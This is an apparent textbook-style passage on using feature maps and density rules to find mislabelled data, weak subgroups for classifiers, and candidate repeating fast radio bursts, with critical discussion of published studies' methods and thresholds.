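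Inputs can cluster together for several reasons at once. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade, 2023) studies how vision networks represent objects such as cars. For each image, the researchers found the combination of a layer's activations that best separated the object from its background, then compared these combinations across images. In one example, cars split into near and distant groups. In another, cars, buses and trucks overlap in an early layer of an object-detection network. The combinations also depend on the background, so two groups of cars could differ in distance, in surroundings or in both.

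The Reeb networks that Liu and colleagues made from ten ImageNet classes contain clearer subtypes. Church photographs split into interiors and exteriors, and golf-ball photographs split into groups with one large ball, many small balls, a person playing, or a ball lying on grass. Gas pumps also split into visually distinct groups. But some groups of English springer spaniels had little in common except a dominant background, and one group of "parachutes" showed hardly anything but sky, which suggests the model may be using the surroundings.

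An image with two objects can produce a bridge even when neither object is ambiguous. In a separate comparison on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, Liu and colleagues found that one network often predicted "chain" when a photograph contained both a hook and a chain. Other photographs showed a desk, a monitor and a desktop computer, any of which could have been the label. The problem is that the dataset allows only one label per image, and calling such an image "uncertain" would hide this.

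### Cars labelled "cassette player"

The best example of a small island comes from the same ten-class dataset, Imagenette. Liu and colleagues found seven photographs among the gas pumps that were labeled "cassette player" but simply showed cars. They suspect the pictures came from advertisements for cars with a cassette player. These photographs probably appear near the gas pumps on the map because many photographs of gas pumps also contain cars.

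These seven photographs stood out because of their neighbours. A list of the model's errors would have missed most of them. Liu and colleagues retrained the network's last layer 100 times, and on average only 1.3 of the seven counted as errors. For the rest, the network gave the same incorrect label as the dataset.

To see whether the finding was stable, Liu and colleagues made a Reeb network for each of the 100 models. They counted the problem as visible if most of the seven photographs lay in the same piece of the network, close together and next to images of another class. The problem was visible in all 100 networks. All seven photographs met the conditions in 74 of them, six did in 22, and four or five did in the remaining four. They also drew 10,000 random groups of seven from one of the networks, and none met the conditions.

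These checks are weaker than they look. Retraining the last layer changes the predictions but not the underlying features, so every Reeb network started from essentially the same neighbour graph. The conditions also describe a group that Liu and colleagues had already found, so it is unsurprising that random groups failed to meet them. The photographs are the convincing evidence, since anyone can see that they show cars.

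Influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affects a prediction, also identified confusing "cassette player" images. The method took almost four hours for 12,894 training images, compared with about a minute for the Reeb network. The Reeb network also grouped similar mistakes, which made their common cause easier to see.

### Labels that overlap

Sometimes two classes share a group because the labels are unclear. Liu and colleagues examined a model that sorts Amazon products into ten categories, using words from their reviews and links between products that people buy together. Its predictions mixed "Routers" with "Networking Products" and "Data Storage" with "Computer Components".

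The mixed groups were mixed because many of their products were modems, wireless access points and repeaters, which are hard to separate from routers. A purer group of networking products contained mainly network adapters and hubs. Likewise, the storage products that the model confused with computer components were often internal drives, which are both storage devices and computer components. The storage products it classified more cleanly were mostly external drives.

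Liu and colleagues' labeling method probably added to the problem. Amazon lists several categories for each product, and they took the first match, starting from the most general. A router whose list also included "Networking Products" would therefore get the broader label. But a newer model confused the same categories, both on this dataset and on an older version that other researchers had built. A better model is unlikely to help much when the correct label depends on how someone wrote the list, but merging the categories or allowing two labels per product would help.

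### Wrong annotations on chest X-rays

Only a specialist can check the label on an X-ray, unlike the label on a picture of a car or cassette player, so it matters how many images the method sends for checking. Liu and colleagues used a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays, labelled by a program that searched the radiologists' reports for 14 diseases. Experts had separately labelled 810 of the test images, and for 222 of these they disagreed with the original label about whether the patient was normal.

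To find wrong labels, Liu and colleagues compared the model's error according to the original label with an error estimated from the Reeb network, which depends on the labels of nearby training images. They flagged a label as suspicious when the two values differed by more than 0.5. Suppose the model calls an X-ray abnormal and the original label is "normal", so the error according to that label is 1. If most nearby training images are labeled abnormal, the estimated error might be only 0.2, and the label would be flagged.

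They flagged 265 of the 810 images, and the experts' labels confirmed that 138 of these were mislabeled. A random selection of 265 images would have included about 73 mislabeled ones. The precision was 0.52 and the recall 0.62. Across all thresholds, the AUC was 0.75, compared with 0.60 for a simpler method that uses only the model's confidence in the given label.

That would save a radiologist time, but the method is not accurate enough to correct labels automatically. Nearly half the labels it flagged were right, and it missed 84 wrong ones. It also relies on neighbours whose labels came from the same program. If that program always misread a certain phrase, the neighbours could have the same wrong label and make it look correct.

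### A map of neutrino events

A map of scientific data can be easier to interpret because researchers already know which features should matter. *End-to-end analysis using image classification* (Aurisano and Whitehead, 2022) describes a t-SNE map from NOvA, an experiment that detects neutrinos. NOvA's network identifies the type of a neutrino collision from images of the particles it produces. The map is made from the 1,024 features that the network computes for each image before classifying it.

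Aurisano and Whitehead looked at examples from across the map and found that the images changed gradually along both axes. Long, straight tracks dominated the images on the right, and spreading showers of particles those on the left. The number of separate objects increased from bottom to top.

The pictures that particles leave in the detector explain where most of the classes lie on the map. Muon neutrinos usually leave a long track and electron neutrinos a shower, so they lie on opposite sides. Neutral-current collisions produce neither a muon nor an electron, but other particles can look like either, so these collisions lie in between. Cosmic rays, mostly single muons, gather at the lower right. Tau neutrinos mix with the other neutrinos because the tau particle can decay in several ways, each of which leaves a different picture.

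Aurisano and Whitehead suggest two changes based on the map. Because simple cosmic rays are easy to recognise, the training data could include more of the complicated ones that resemble neutrinos. The single tau class could also become several, one for each type of decay.

Their reading of the map is easy to accept too quickly because it agrees with what physicists look for by eye, but the axes of a t-SNE map have no fixed meaning. The training images come from simulations, so the particles in each one are known. A direct check would be to count the tracks and showers in new simulated events and see how well the counts predict the features.

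### Searching for groups with high error

Looking through a map takes time, and people tend to notice the patterns they expect. Slice discovery automates part of the work by searching for groups of similar inputs on which a model makes many errors. A slice is a subset of the data whose members share some property.

d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, search the penultimate features for a region where the model's average loss is high. The loss is a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the true class. If input $i$ has features $x_i$ and loss $\ell_i$, the method chooses a centre $\mu$ and a width, set by $\tau$, to make the weighted average loss as large as possible:

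$$\max_{\mu,\tau}\ \frac{\sum_i k_i\ell_i}{\sum_i k_i},\qquad k_i=\max\big(1-\tau\|x_i-\mu\|^2,\,0\big),\qquad \sum_i k_i\ge S$$

The weight $k_i$ is 1 at the centre of the region and falls to 0 at its edge. Without the minimum total weight $S$, the region would shrink until it held only the few worst errors. d'Eon and colleagues set $S$ to 2% of the dataset for images and 5% for other data. After finding one region, the method lowers the losses there and searches again.

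In one test, the researchers ran DistilBERT, a small language model trained to classify English sentences as positive or negative, on 20,000 Amazon reviews. Reading the reviews in each region revealed little, so they looked for words that were much more common in that region than in the rest of the data. The first region contained reviews in Spanish, which the model consistently classified as negative. Another contained long reviews of novels, and a third complaints and comments about customer service.

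By contrast, nearly all the reviews with the highest individual losses had wrong labels, such as a four- or five-star rating on a review that called the CD "a waste of money". Sorting inputs by loss is therefore a good way to find label errors, while searching for a region is better for finding a type of input that the model handles badly. d'Eon and colleagues judged their regions by inspection, so we can't tell from these results how many weak groups the method missed.

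### Scoring the search against known failures

In *Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) measured this by building 1,235 test cases in which they knew the weak group in advance. The cases used photographs, X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In some, a subclass was rare in training. In others, its labels were often wrong, or the class usually appeared together with something else, so the model could rely on the wrong feature.

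Their own method, Domino, uses vectors from a separate network trained to match inputs with text, such as CLIP for photographs. It assumes that the inputs in each group $j$ have normally distributed vectors $z$, a typical mix of true labels $y$ and a typical mix of predictions $\hat y$. The probability that input $i$ belongs to the group is then

$$P(j\mid i)\propto \pi_j\,\mathcal N(z_i;\mu_j,\Sigma_j)\,\big[P_j(y_i)\,P_j(\hat y_i)\big]^{\gamma}$$

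where $\pi_j$ is the share of inputs in the group. A larger $\gamma$ makes each group more uniform in its type of error, and a smaller one makes its contents more alike.

Domino found the known group in 36% of the cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. It can also suggest a name for the group by averaging the group's vectors, subtracting the average for the group's most common class, and picking the phrase whose text vector best matches the result. On photographs, the correct name ranked first among thousands of phrases in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the cause of the errors. Most of the suggested names were therefore wrong, so they are guesses to test.

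On photographs, CLIP's vectors gave much better results than the classifier's own final-layer features. Among the ten inputs that most clearly belonged to a group, the share from the true weak group was nearly 15 percentage points higher. The difference was much smaller when the classifier relied on a misleading feature, presumably because its final layer then had to encode that feature. So if a map of the classifier's features shows no pattern in the errors, mapping the same inputs with another network's vectors is worth trying.

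For errors caused by a misleading feature, Domino's grouping also did worse than dividing the inputs by true and predicted label. That division is quick, so it should come first.

### PlaneSpot and the case for two dimensions

Plumb and colleagues proposed PlaneSpot, which uses a two-dimensional map to find groups of inputs that a model often misclassifies. It takes all the inputs of one true class and reduces their penultimate-layer features to two coordinates with scvis, a method that combines t-SNE with a neural network. The model's confidence in the true class, multiplied by a small weight, becomes a third coordinate. PlaneSpot then groups the points by fitting a Gaussian mixture and ranks the groups by error rate times number of errors. A group of 50 inputs with 20 errors scores 8, while a group of four inputs that are all misclassified scores 4.

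To score the methods, Plumb and colleagues generated simple pictures of shapes and trained networks to detect squares. They gave every training image in certain groups, called blindspots, the wrong label. The trained networks were almost always right outside the blindspots and almost always wrong inside them, so the researchers knew every blindspot a method should find. A group returned by a method counted toward a blindspot if at least 80% of the group's images were inside it. The method got credit for the blindspot if the groups that counted covered at least 80% of it. A second test used photographs from the COCO collection and lowered both thresholds to 50%.

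| Method | Blindspots found, shapes | False groups, shapes | Blindspots found, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |

Barlow is an older method based on a decision tree. All four methods did worse when a model had several blindspots, often because they merged two blindspots into one group. Even the best method missed about half of the blindspots in real photographs, so finding none does not mean that the model has none.

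Plumb and colleagues also varied the number of dimensions:

| Reduction | Dimensions | Blindspots found, shapes | Blindspots found, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| scvis | 2 | 85% | 48% |
| scvis | 4 | 86% | – |
| scvis | 8 | 66% | – |
| scvis | 16 | 53% | – |
| t-SNE | 2 | 86% | 48% |
| PCA | 2 | 70% | 33% |

PlaneSpot seems to go against de Bodt and colleagues' advice not to look for clusters on a two-dimensional map, but it also uses a confidence coordinate. Without that coordinate, it found 57% of the blindspots in a set of 20 trial models, compared with 95% at the best weight. Ranking clusters by their errors adds a check that ordinary clustering lacks, since a false cluster with no unusual error rate would rank low.

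The test may favour PlaneSpot too. To learn the wrong labels, a network had to tell the blindspot images apart from the rest, so its features probably separated them unusually well. When Plumb and colleagues instead left the blindspot images out of training, none of 50 attempts produced the intended weaknesses. They acknowledge that natural blindspots may differ from the ones they created. The results support using a map to find possible weak groups, particularly since some known blindspots formed small or oddly shaped clusters that a person could see but a standard algorithm would probably miss.

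A method that searches for a model's errors can make them seem more common than they are. Plumb and colleagues describe a model that is right on 90% of photographs of zebras with people. A search could return only the 10% that the model got wrong, and the user would think that it always fails on such photographs. Plumb and colleagues propose collecting new photographs that match the description and measuring the model's error rate on those.

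### Changing the suspected feature

A description can predict group membership perfectly and still be wrong about the cause. If every photo of a dog on grass came from the same camera, "on grass" and "taken with this camera" would fit equally well. To tell them apart, the practitioner can change only one feature and run the altered input through the model.

To test whether grass is what the dogs in one group have in common, the practitioner cuts 200 reserved dogs out of their grassy backgrounds, pastes them onto carpets, and scores each new photograph with the linear classifier that defines the groups. If grass is the cause, most of the scores should cross the gap between the groups. Pasting can leave visible edges, so the practitioner also needs to paste the same dogs onto different grass for comparison. If 150 of the 200 cross the gap on carpet and only 12 do on new grass, the background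 is a good explanation. If 140 cross in both cases, the editing itself is moving the scores. Dogs from the other group, moved from carpet to grass, should cross in the opposite direction.

The same reasoning works for text. To test whether Spanish caused the errors on Amazon reviews, one could translate the Spanish reviews into English and see whether the predictions improve. Translation also simplifies the wording, so a useful comparison would be English reviews translated into Spanish and back.

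In an occlusion test, which needs no editing skill, the practitioner covers one small patch of an image at a time and records how much the model's score falls. Aurisano and Whitehead show the result for one electron neutrino in the NOvA detector, using a patch of five by five pixels. Although the collision had produced many particles, the score fell only when the patch covered the area near the start of the electron's shower. Physicists look there too, because an electron leaves a short track before its shower begins and a photon does not. The result was also reassuring because the score did not depend on the debris from the atomic nucleus, which the simulations reproduce less accurately.

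This is a single event, so it does not establish what the network uses in general. Covering a patch also suits detector images better than photographs. Most pixels in a detector image are already empty, but the model may never have seen a photograph of a dog with a black square on it, and the score could fall for that reason alone.

Rauber and colleagues removed the double clusters of light and dark digits by applying an edge filter to a whole dataset. But they also retrained the networks, so their result reflects changes to both the images and the models. Running altered images through the original model isolates the effect of changing the images.

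Recording the logits as well as the features helps show whether the model uses the background to recognise dogs. If changing a dog's background from grass to carpet shifts the image's features across the gap between clusters but hardly changes its logits, the model detects the background without using it much to recognise dogs. If the dog logit also drops sharply, the model depends on grass and is likely to misclassify dogs photographed indoors.

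## Classifying new inputs from nearby labelled examples

Once practitioners know what the groups in a dataset have in common, they can label a new input using the labelled examples around it. This density rule is useful when the classes of interest are not the ones the model learned. For example, a model may have a "dog" class but no "dog on grass" class, yet its features may place a new image of a dog among examples that someone has labelled "dog on grass". The rule can be applied to the original vectors or to a map.

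### Three density rules

The simplest rule is a vote. If $k_c$ of the $k$ labelled examples nearest to a new input $x$ belong to class $c$, the estimated probability of that class is its share of the votes:

$$\hat P(c\mid x)=\frac{k_c}{k}$$

Kernel density estimation treats each class separately. It puts a small bump $K_h$ of width $h$, such as a bell curve, on each of the $n_c$ labelled examples of class $c$ and averages their heights at $x$:

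$$\hat f_c(x)=\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i\in c}K_h(x-x_i)$$

Bayes' rule then combines these densities with $\pi_c$, the share of inputs that belong to class $c$ where the rule will be used:

$$\hat P(c\mid x)=\frac{\pi_c\,\hat f_c(x)}{\sum_l \pi_l\,\hat f_l(x)}$$

A cluster rule labels a whole cluster at once. If a cluster $C$ has $|C|$ inputs, and $m_C$ of them are known examples of the class, every input in it gets the label when

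$$\frac{m_C}{|C|}\ge\tau$$

for some threshold $\tau$. This ignores where in the cluster the known examples lie. If they all sit at one end, the inputs at the other end get the same label anyway.

The vote and Bayes' rule can favour different classes for the same input. Suppose someone has labelled 400 examples of class A and 40 of class B, and that 8 of the As and 4 of the Bs lie near a new input. The vote gives A a probability of 8/12, or 67%. But only 2% of the As are nearby, compared with 10% of the Bs. If the two classes are equally common in use, Bayes' rule gives B a probability of 0.10/(0.02 + 0.10), or 83%.

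| Class frequencies in use | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 As for every B | 67% | 33% |
| Equal | 17% | 83% |
| 99 As for every B | 95% | 5% |

The top row matches the vote because the labelled set also has ten As for every B. So the vote is right if the labelled examples are a random sample of the inputs the rule will be used on, but not if someone searched for Bs because they were rare, or stopped labelling As at a convenient number.

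Bayes' rule can correct for the number of examples in each class, but not for unrepresentative examples. If all 40 examples of class B were photographs taken in daylight, the estimated density of B would be too low for photographs taken at night.

### When to make no decision

All three rules can return a confident answer even when no labelled example is near the input. Suppose each class has one labelled example, the bumps are bell curves, and a new input lies 10 widths from the A example and 11 from the B example. Both heights are practically zero because the input resembles neither class, but their ratio is about 36,000, so Bayes' rule gives A a probability of more than 99.99%.

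A practical rule therefore refuses to decide when the total density is below some floor $\delta$:

$$\sum_c\pi_c\,\hat f_c(x)<\delta$$

One way to set the floor is to use the total density that 95% of held-out labelled inputs exceed. The rule then rejects about 5% of ordinary inputs and, with luck, most of the strange ones. Requiring a minimum number of labelled neighbours is also worthwhile, because a few labels can change the probabilities noticeably. In the example above, two fewer Bs near the input would have lowered the probability of B from 83% to 71%.

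### Repeating radio bursts

Astronomers have applied the cluster rule several times to closely related data on fast radio bursts, with very different thresholds. These bursts are flashes of radio waves, nearly all from other galaxies, that last about a thousandth of a second. Astronomers have detected several bursts from some sources, known as repeaters, but only one from most. The maps in these studies show measured properties of the bursts, such as duration, brightness and frequency range, rather than classifier outputs, but the density rules work in the same way.

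Chen, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021), in *Uncloaking hidden repeating fast radio bursts with unsupervised machine learning*, used the first catalogue from CHIME, a Canadian radio telescope. They mapped 594 sub-bursts (the separate peaks within bursts) with UMAP, using 13 properties of each, and found nine clusters on the map with HDBSCAN. If more than 10% of a cluster were known repeaters, they called everything else in it a repeater candidate. The three clusters above this threshold contained 188 of the 474 sources with a single known burst.

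In *Unsupervised Machine Learning for Classifying CHIME Fast Radio Bursts*, Qiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) added a newer catalogue of repeaters and raised the threshold to 30%. They clustered the same UMAP map with k-means, which gave 299 candidates, and with HDBSCAN, which gave 157.

*Machine learning classification of baseband data of CHIME FRBs* (Madheshwaran, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2025) raised the threshold again, to 37%. Its data had a time resolution a thousand times finer but covered only 133 bursts. The paper reports 15 candidates, 14 of which were also on the 2021 list. Another 31 bursts in the sample had been candidates in 2021 but no longer qualified.

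Sun, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the spectral morphological division of fast radio bursts*, mapped 4,527 sub-bursts from CHIME's much larger second catalogue and found two clusters. One cluster held 1,090 of the 1,154 bursts from known repeaters, so they set no numerical threshold. That cluster also held 1,518 bursts from sources not known to repeat.

| Study | Known repeaters, share of the map | Threshold | Candidates | Share of apparent non-repeaters |
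|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 16% | 10% | 188 sources | 40% |
| 2024, k-means | 31% | 30% | 299 bursts | 59% |
| 2024, HDBSCAN | 31% | 30% | 157 bursts | 31% |
| 2025 | 8% | 37% | 15 bursts | 12% |
| 2026 | 25% | None | 1,518 bursts | 45% |

### What the thresholds mean

A threshold is hard to interpret without the share of known repeaters on the whole map. In 2021 that share was 16%, so a cluster with a below-average share of repeaters could have passed the 10% threshold, but none did. The three clusters that qualified had 27%, 29% and 37%, and the others had at most 3%, so any threshold between 3% and 27% would have given the same list.

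The choice of clustering method mattered more for the 2024 map. Known repeaters made up 31% of that map, mainly because the added catalogue contained only repeaters. One k-means cluster passed the 30% threshold with 33% known repeaters, hardly more than the map as a whole, and supplied 196 of the 299 candidates. The clusters that qualified with HDBSCAN had 43%, 70% and 81% known repeaters, which is better evidence. HDBSCAN also left 59 bursts outside every cluster. Qiang and colleagues took no candidates from these bursts, so the bursts served as a "no decision" region.

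The 2025 threshold of 37% would have removed all three of the 2021 clusters and the weaker k-means cluster from the earlier maps. But it is less strict than it looks, because the 2025 clusters were tiny. In these clusters, known repeaters made up 3 of 8, 3 of 7 and 4 of 10 bursts, and losing one known repeater would have put any of them below 37%.

Madheshwaran and colleagues chose 37% as the highest threshold that kept the rule's performance at about 90%. They call this measure precision, but the value matches recall, the share of known repeaters that the rule finds. The rule found 10 of 11. They therefore tuned the threshold on the same few labels that they used to judge the rule.

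Recall is also easy to raise by flagging more bursts. The k-means rule found every known repeater, but only by putting 72% of all the bursts in repeater clusters. Sharma and Rajpaul (2024), in *Positive and unlabelled machine learning reveals new fast radio burst repeater candidates*, use a score by Lee and Liu that takes this into account:

$$L^2=\frac{r^2}{P(\hat y=1)}$$

Here $r$ is the recall and $P(\hat y=1)$ is the share of all bursts that the rule flags. The score can be computed without known non-repeaters. It equals the precision times the recall, divided by the unknown share of true repeaters, which is the same for every rule tested on the same data. Flagging everything scores 1, and flagging at random scores less. On the 2024 map, k-means scores 1.40. HDBSCAN's shorter list scores higher, at 1.58, even if the 14 known repeaters it left outside the clusters count as missed, which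 lowers its recall from 93% to 87%.

### Counting bursts or sources

An active repeater can contribute dozens of bursts to the map, while an apparent non-repeater usually contributes one. The 1,154 repeater bursts in the 2026 study came from only 83 sources. Bursts from one source tend to be similar, so they can cluster like near-copies of a photograph, and each one the rule finds counts as another success.

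Sun and colleagues checked how much this mattered by representing each source by the first sub-burst of its earliest burst. The map again showed two clusters, but recall fell from 94% to 72%, because 23 of the 83 repeaters landed among the bursts that look like non-repeaters. For a newly detected source, 72% is the relevant figure, because astronomers have only its first burst.

Counting sources instead of bursts also affects whether a cluster passes a threshold. Known repeaters produced 25% of the bursts but make up only 2.5% of the sources. If the repeater-like cluster still held about 45% of the apparent non-repeaters, its 60 known repeaters would make up roughly 4% of it, too few to pass any of the earlier thresholds. The same problem arises with photographs if one camera or one video supplies most of the labelled examples.

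### Why "not seen to repeat" is not a negative label

A second burst proves that a source repeats, but the absence of one proves very little. If a source bursts at random at an average rate $\rho$ per hour, the probability of detecting nothing more in $T$ hours of observation is

$$P(\text{miss})=e^{-\rho T}$$

A source that bursts once in 1,000 hours would show no second burst in 50 hours of observation 95% of the time. Sun and colleagues made this calculation for the apparent non-repeaters in the repeater-like cluster, averaging over an assumed range of burst rates. Even with a telescope that never missed a faint burst, 88% of these sources would have had a more than 80% chance of showing no repetition. With CHIME's actual sensitivity, the share was 95.5%. Many repeaters could therefore be on the map labelled as non-repeaters, although the exact percentages depend on the assumed rates.

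Treating these bursts as negative examples teaches a classifier that hidden repeaters are what non-repeaters look like. Sharma and Rajpaul treat them as unlabelled instead, an approach called positive and unlabelled learning. One of their methods, by Elkan and Noto, first trains an ordinary classifier to predict whether a burst has the label "repeater" ($s=1$), then corrects for the repeaters that have no label yet ($y=1$ for any true repeater):

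$$P(y=1\mid x)=\frac{P(s=1\mid x)}{c},\qquad c=P(s=1\mid y=1)$$

The constant $c$ is the share of true repeaters that astronomers have already identified. The method estimates it as the classifier's average output for held-out known repeaters. If a quarter of all repeaters are known, and 20% of the bursts in a region are labelled as repeaters, the corrected probability there is 80%. If half are known, it is 40%. The share of known repeaters in a cluster is therefore lower than the probability that a burst in it comes from a repeater.

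The correction assumes that the known repeaters are a random sample of all repeaters. Sharma and Rajpaul call this reasonable but imperfect, since bright repeat bursts are probably easier to detect. Known repeaters in the 2026 study also tend to be closer than apparent non-repeaters, and a faint second burst is harder to detect from far away. The 2021 and 2024 maps included redshift, an estimate of distance, among the properties, so a cluster with many known repeaters may partly be a cluster of nearby sources, where astronomers had a better chance of seeing the repetition.

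Sharma and Rajpaul trained five classifiers of this type on 1,000 random selections of the data. They kept a burst as a candidate if at least three of the five flagged it in more than 100 of the 1,000 rounds. This gave 66 candidates, 18 of which were not listed in the three earlier studies they used for comparison. The five classifiers scored between 2.01 and 2.12 on the $L^2$ measure, while eight ordinary classifiers scored between 1.60 and 2.21. The specialised classifiers' scores varied less between selections, but they don't show that these classifiers were more accurate.

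Even some positive labels are uncertain. For 14 apparent repeaters, CHIME's astronomers could not rule out that the bursts came from separate sources in nearly the same direction. Qiang and colleagues counted these as repeaters, but Sharma and Rajpaul left them unlabelled, and their classifiers flagged only 10 of the 32 sub-bursts from these candidates as repeaters.

### Candidates that later repeated

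The best test of a list of candidate repeaters is whether the sources on it later repeat. Six sources listed as non-repeaters in the first catalogue had produced further bursts by the next catalogue. In the 2024 study, k-means placed the first bursts from five of these sources in repeater clusters, and HDBSCAN placed the first bursts from four there.

The long lists make these results less impressive. The k-means rule flagged 59% of the apparent non-repeaters, and picking bursts at random at that rate would catch at least five of the six about 21% of the time. HDBSCAN flagged 31%, and random picks at that rate would catch at least four about 8% of the time. The test was also not blind, because the map included later bursts from the same six sources, labelled as repeaters.

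Both methods missed FRB 20180910A, whose first burst was short and covered a wide range of frequencies, like a typical burst from a non-repeater. Qiang and colleagues suggest that its three bursts might come from different sources in the same galaxy. The simpler explanation is that some repeaters also produce bursts like those of non-repeaters. In the 2026 study, 34 of the 83 repeaters had at least one burst in the non-repeater-like cluster.

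A few sources were predicted to repeat before they were seen to do so. FRB 20190110C was on the 2021 list, and CHIME's astronomers confirmed in 2025 that it repeats. Sun and colleagues report that two candidates from their earlier study, FRB 20190208C and FRB 20190329A, have also repeated. Judging the lists properly would also require knowing how many newly confirmed repeaters they missed.

Failed searches provide even less evidence. Madheshwaran and colleagues mention that other astronomers observed three of the candidates for ten minutes each with FAST, a very sensitive Chinese radio telescope, and detected nothing. A source that burst once an hour on average would produce no bursts in 85% of such observations.

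The studies support the idea that bursts from known repeaters tend to last longer and cover a narrower range of frequencies than other bursts. This gives astronomers a reason to watch some sources before others. The studies do not establish what share of the sources repeat, because their lists of proposed repeaters range from 12% to 59% of the apparent non-repeaters.

### Density as a measure of confidence

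For classifier outputs, density can also indicate which predictions to trust, without any new labels. DarkSight, which places each input where a simple student model can reproduce its prediction vector, comes with a score of this kind. Xu and colleagues estimate the density of all the mapped points at an input's position $y$:

$$\hat p(y)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}K_h(y-y_i)$$

A low score means that few other inputs have a similar prediction vector. Unlike entropy, the score can be lower for a cat prediction with airplane as the second most likely class than for one with dog second, because the model gives few cat images a high airplane probability.

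Xu and colleagues estimate the density on the map because it is awkward to estimate from prediction vectors. The probabilities in each vector must add up to 1, which confines the vectors to a bounded space, and common methods may overestimate the density near its edges, where confident predictions lie. Centred logits avoid those edges, so a practitioner can also compute the score from them to check whether the map adds anything.

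An accuracy–rejection curve tests such a score. The practitioner sorts the held-out inputs by confidence, removes the least confident ones and measures the accuracy on the rest. Suppose a model makes 80 errors on 1,000 photographs, and 50 of them are among the 100 photographs with the lowest density. Rejecting those 100 raises the accuracy from 92% to 96.7%, while rejecting 100 at random would leave it at about 92%. DarkSight did better than t-SNE maps in Xu and colleagues' comparison, but a practitioner needs to know how it compares with the model's own top probability, which takes no extra computation.

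Low density can also mean that a class is rare. If a collection has 5,000 dogs and 100 cats, an ordinary cat may get a lower density score than an input whose classification as a dog is doubtful. Computing density separately for each predicted class, and ranking inputs only within their class, removes much of this problem.

### Spreading labels across a map

When very few inputs have labels, a new point may have no labelled neighbours. Label spreading passes labels through the unlabelled points between the new point and the labelled examples. In one version, the optimum-path forest, each point takes the label of the example it can reach by the path whose longest step is shortest. Suppose a point lies 5 units from an example labelled A, with nothing between them, and 8 units from an example labelled B, with other points at every unit along the way. The point takes the label B, because the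 longest step towards B is 1 and the only step towards A is 5.

Benato, Telea, Falcão and colleagues used this method on t-SNE maps of deep features. They trained a network on a few labelled images, mapped its features for all the training images, spread the labels across the map and retrained the network on the resulting labels. They then repeated the cycle. With labels for only 1% to 5% of the images, this improved the network's accuracy on test images.

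That appears to contradict the advice in de Bodt and colleagues' 2025 review not to use a two-dimensional map for further computation. The path rule depends entirely on gaps, and neighbour embeddings can widen, create or close them. A widened gap between two classes stops labels from crossing the boundary. But if t-SNE splits one class and the smaller part has no labelled example, that part takes its labels from whichever cluster is nearest on the map.

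The experiments succeeded under conditions that limit the damage from bad labels. The map supplied labels only for training, the final classifier worked from the images, and the researchers measured its accuracy against true labels. Bad labels from the map would have lowered that accuracy. The radio-burst studies lack this check because the cluster rule's output is the final result and nobody knows the candidates' true labels. De Bodt and colleagues' advice is the right default, and a test on held-out labels is the way to justify an exception.

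### Placing inputs that were not on the map

A density rule on a map needs a position for every new input, but ordinary t-SNE positions only the inputs it was run on. There are three common ways to place a new input.

The most direct way to classify new inputs is to run the mapping method again on the old and new inputs together. Every point can then move, so the practitioner has to find the clusters again. An input's label can also depend on which others arrived with it, because a large batch changes its neighbours and the share of inputs in each class. In the 2024 radio-burst map, for example, mapping the two catalogues together nearly doubled the share of known repeaters. Joint mapping therefore suits a fixed collection that will be analysed once, but works poorly for a stream of new inputs.

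A parametric map uses a neural network, trained with the t-SNE or UMAP objective, to turn each original vector into a position. The network can then place new inputs without moving existing points, and the same input always gets the same position. It needs testing on held-out inputs because it may place training points well but others poorly, and it returns a position for any vector, even one unlike the training data.

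UMAP can also add points to a finished map. Its transform function finds the new input's nearest neighbours among the original vectors and starts the new point at a weighted average of those neighbours' positions on the map. It then adjusts the new point by the usual attraction and repulsion while keeping the old points fixed. Because the nearest neighbours may still be far away in the original space, a photograph of a chair can land inside a cluster of dog photographs, much as Chari and Pachter's random points took on the shape of a map of cells.

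None of these methods can therefore detect an unusual input from its position on the map. The check has to use the original vectors, before the input is mapped. For example, one can measure the distance from the new input to its tenth nearest labelled example and leave the input unclassified if that distance is larger than it is for 95% of held-out inputs.

### Maps that preserve density

t-SNE and UMAP distort density, but this affects Bayes' rule only where it changes the ratio between the densities of A and B. If a map stretches a region to four times its area, both densities there fall to a quarter and their ratio stays the same. The ratio changes only where the map mixes points that were apart or separates points that were together. But the "no decision" floor and the confidence score depend on the density itself, so stretching affects them directly.

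The density-preserving variants den-SNE and densMAP describe the spacing around each point by a local radius, the average squared distance to its neighbours, weighted by affinity:

$$R_i=\frac{\sum_j p_{ij}\,\|x_i-x_j\|^2}{\sum_j p_{ij}}$$

The method computes a matching radius $R'_i$ from the positions on the map and adds a term to the usual objective that rewards a high correlation between $\log R_i$ and $\log R'_i$.

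A map with a high correlation shows which regions are denser, but not by how much. A region a hundred times as dense as another in the original vectors might be only five times as dense on the map. A density rule that uses such a map should therefore have its minimum density set from held-out points on that same map. These variants are most useful for showing people where the data are sparse. For an automatic rule, measuring the distance to the tenth-nearest neighbour among the original vectors is simpler.

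### The same rule in the original vectors

Anyone who proposes to classify inputs on a map should first apply the same rule in the original vectors and compare the two on held-out labels. The comparison takes little work:

1. Divide the labelled examples into five parts, keeping related inputs together.
2. Hide the labels of one part and choose the number of neighbours, the bandwidth and any threshold using only the other four.
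3. Classify the hidden part twice, once from distances in the original vectors and once from distances on the map.
4. Repeat this for each part and compare the accuracy for each class, along with the share of inputs that each version refused to classify.

Keeping related inputs on the same side of the train-test split can make a large difference to measured accuracy. Sub-bursts of the same radio burst share several measurements, so Sharma and Rajpaul always keep them together. They suspect earlier studies overestimated their accuracy by not doing so. Frames from one video or photographs of one dog also need to be kept together.

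If UMAP's transform will place new inputs on the map, it should place the held-out examples too. Most published maps are fitted to all the examples together, which makes the test easier than classifying new inputs. The held-out examples should also have the class frequencies found in use, or the practitioner should reweight the results to reflect them.

A very simple rule is worth including in the comparison. On the 2021 radio-burst map, one ratio accounted for much of the separation: the highest frequency at which a burst was visible divided by the frequency at which it was brightest. Chen and colleagues found that a threshold of 1.4 roughly separated the repeaters and candidates from the rest, and they note that this would allow classification without machine learning. For an image classifier, the equivalent might be the probability of the second most likely class.

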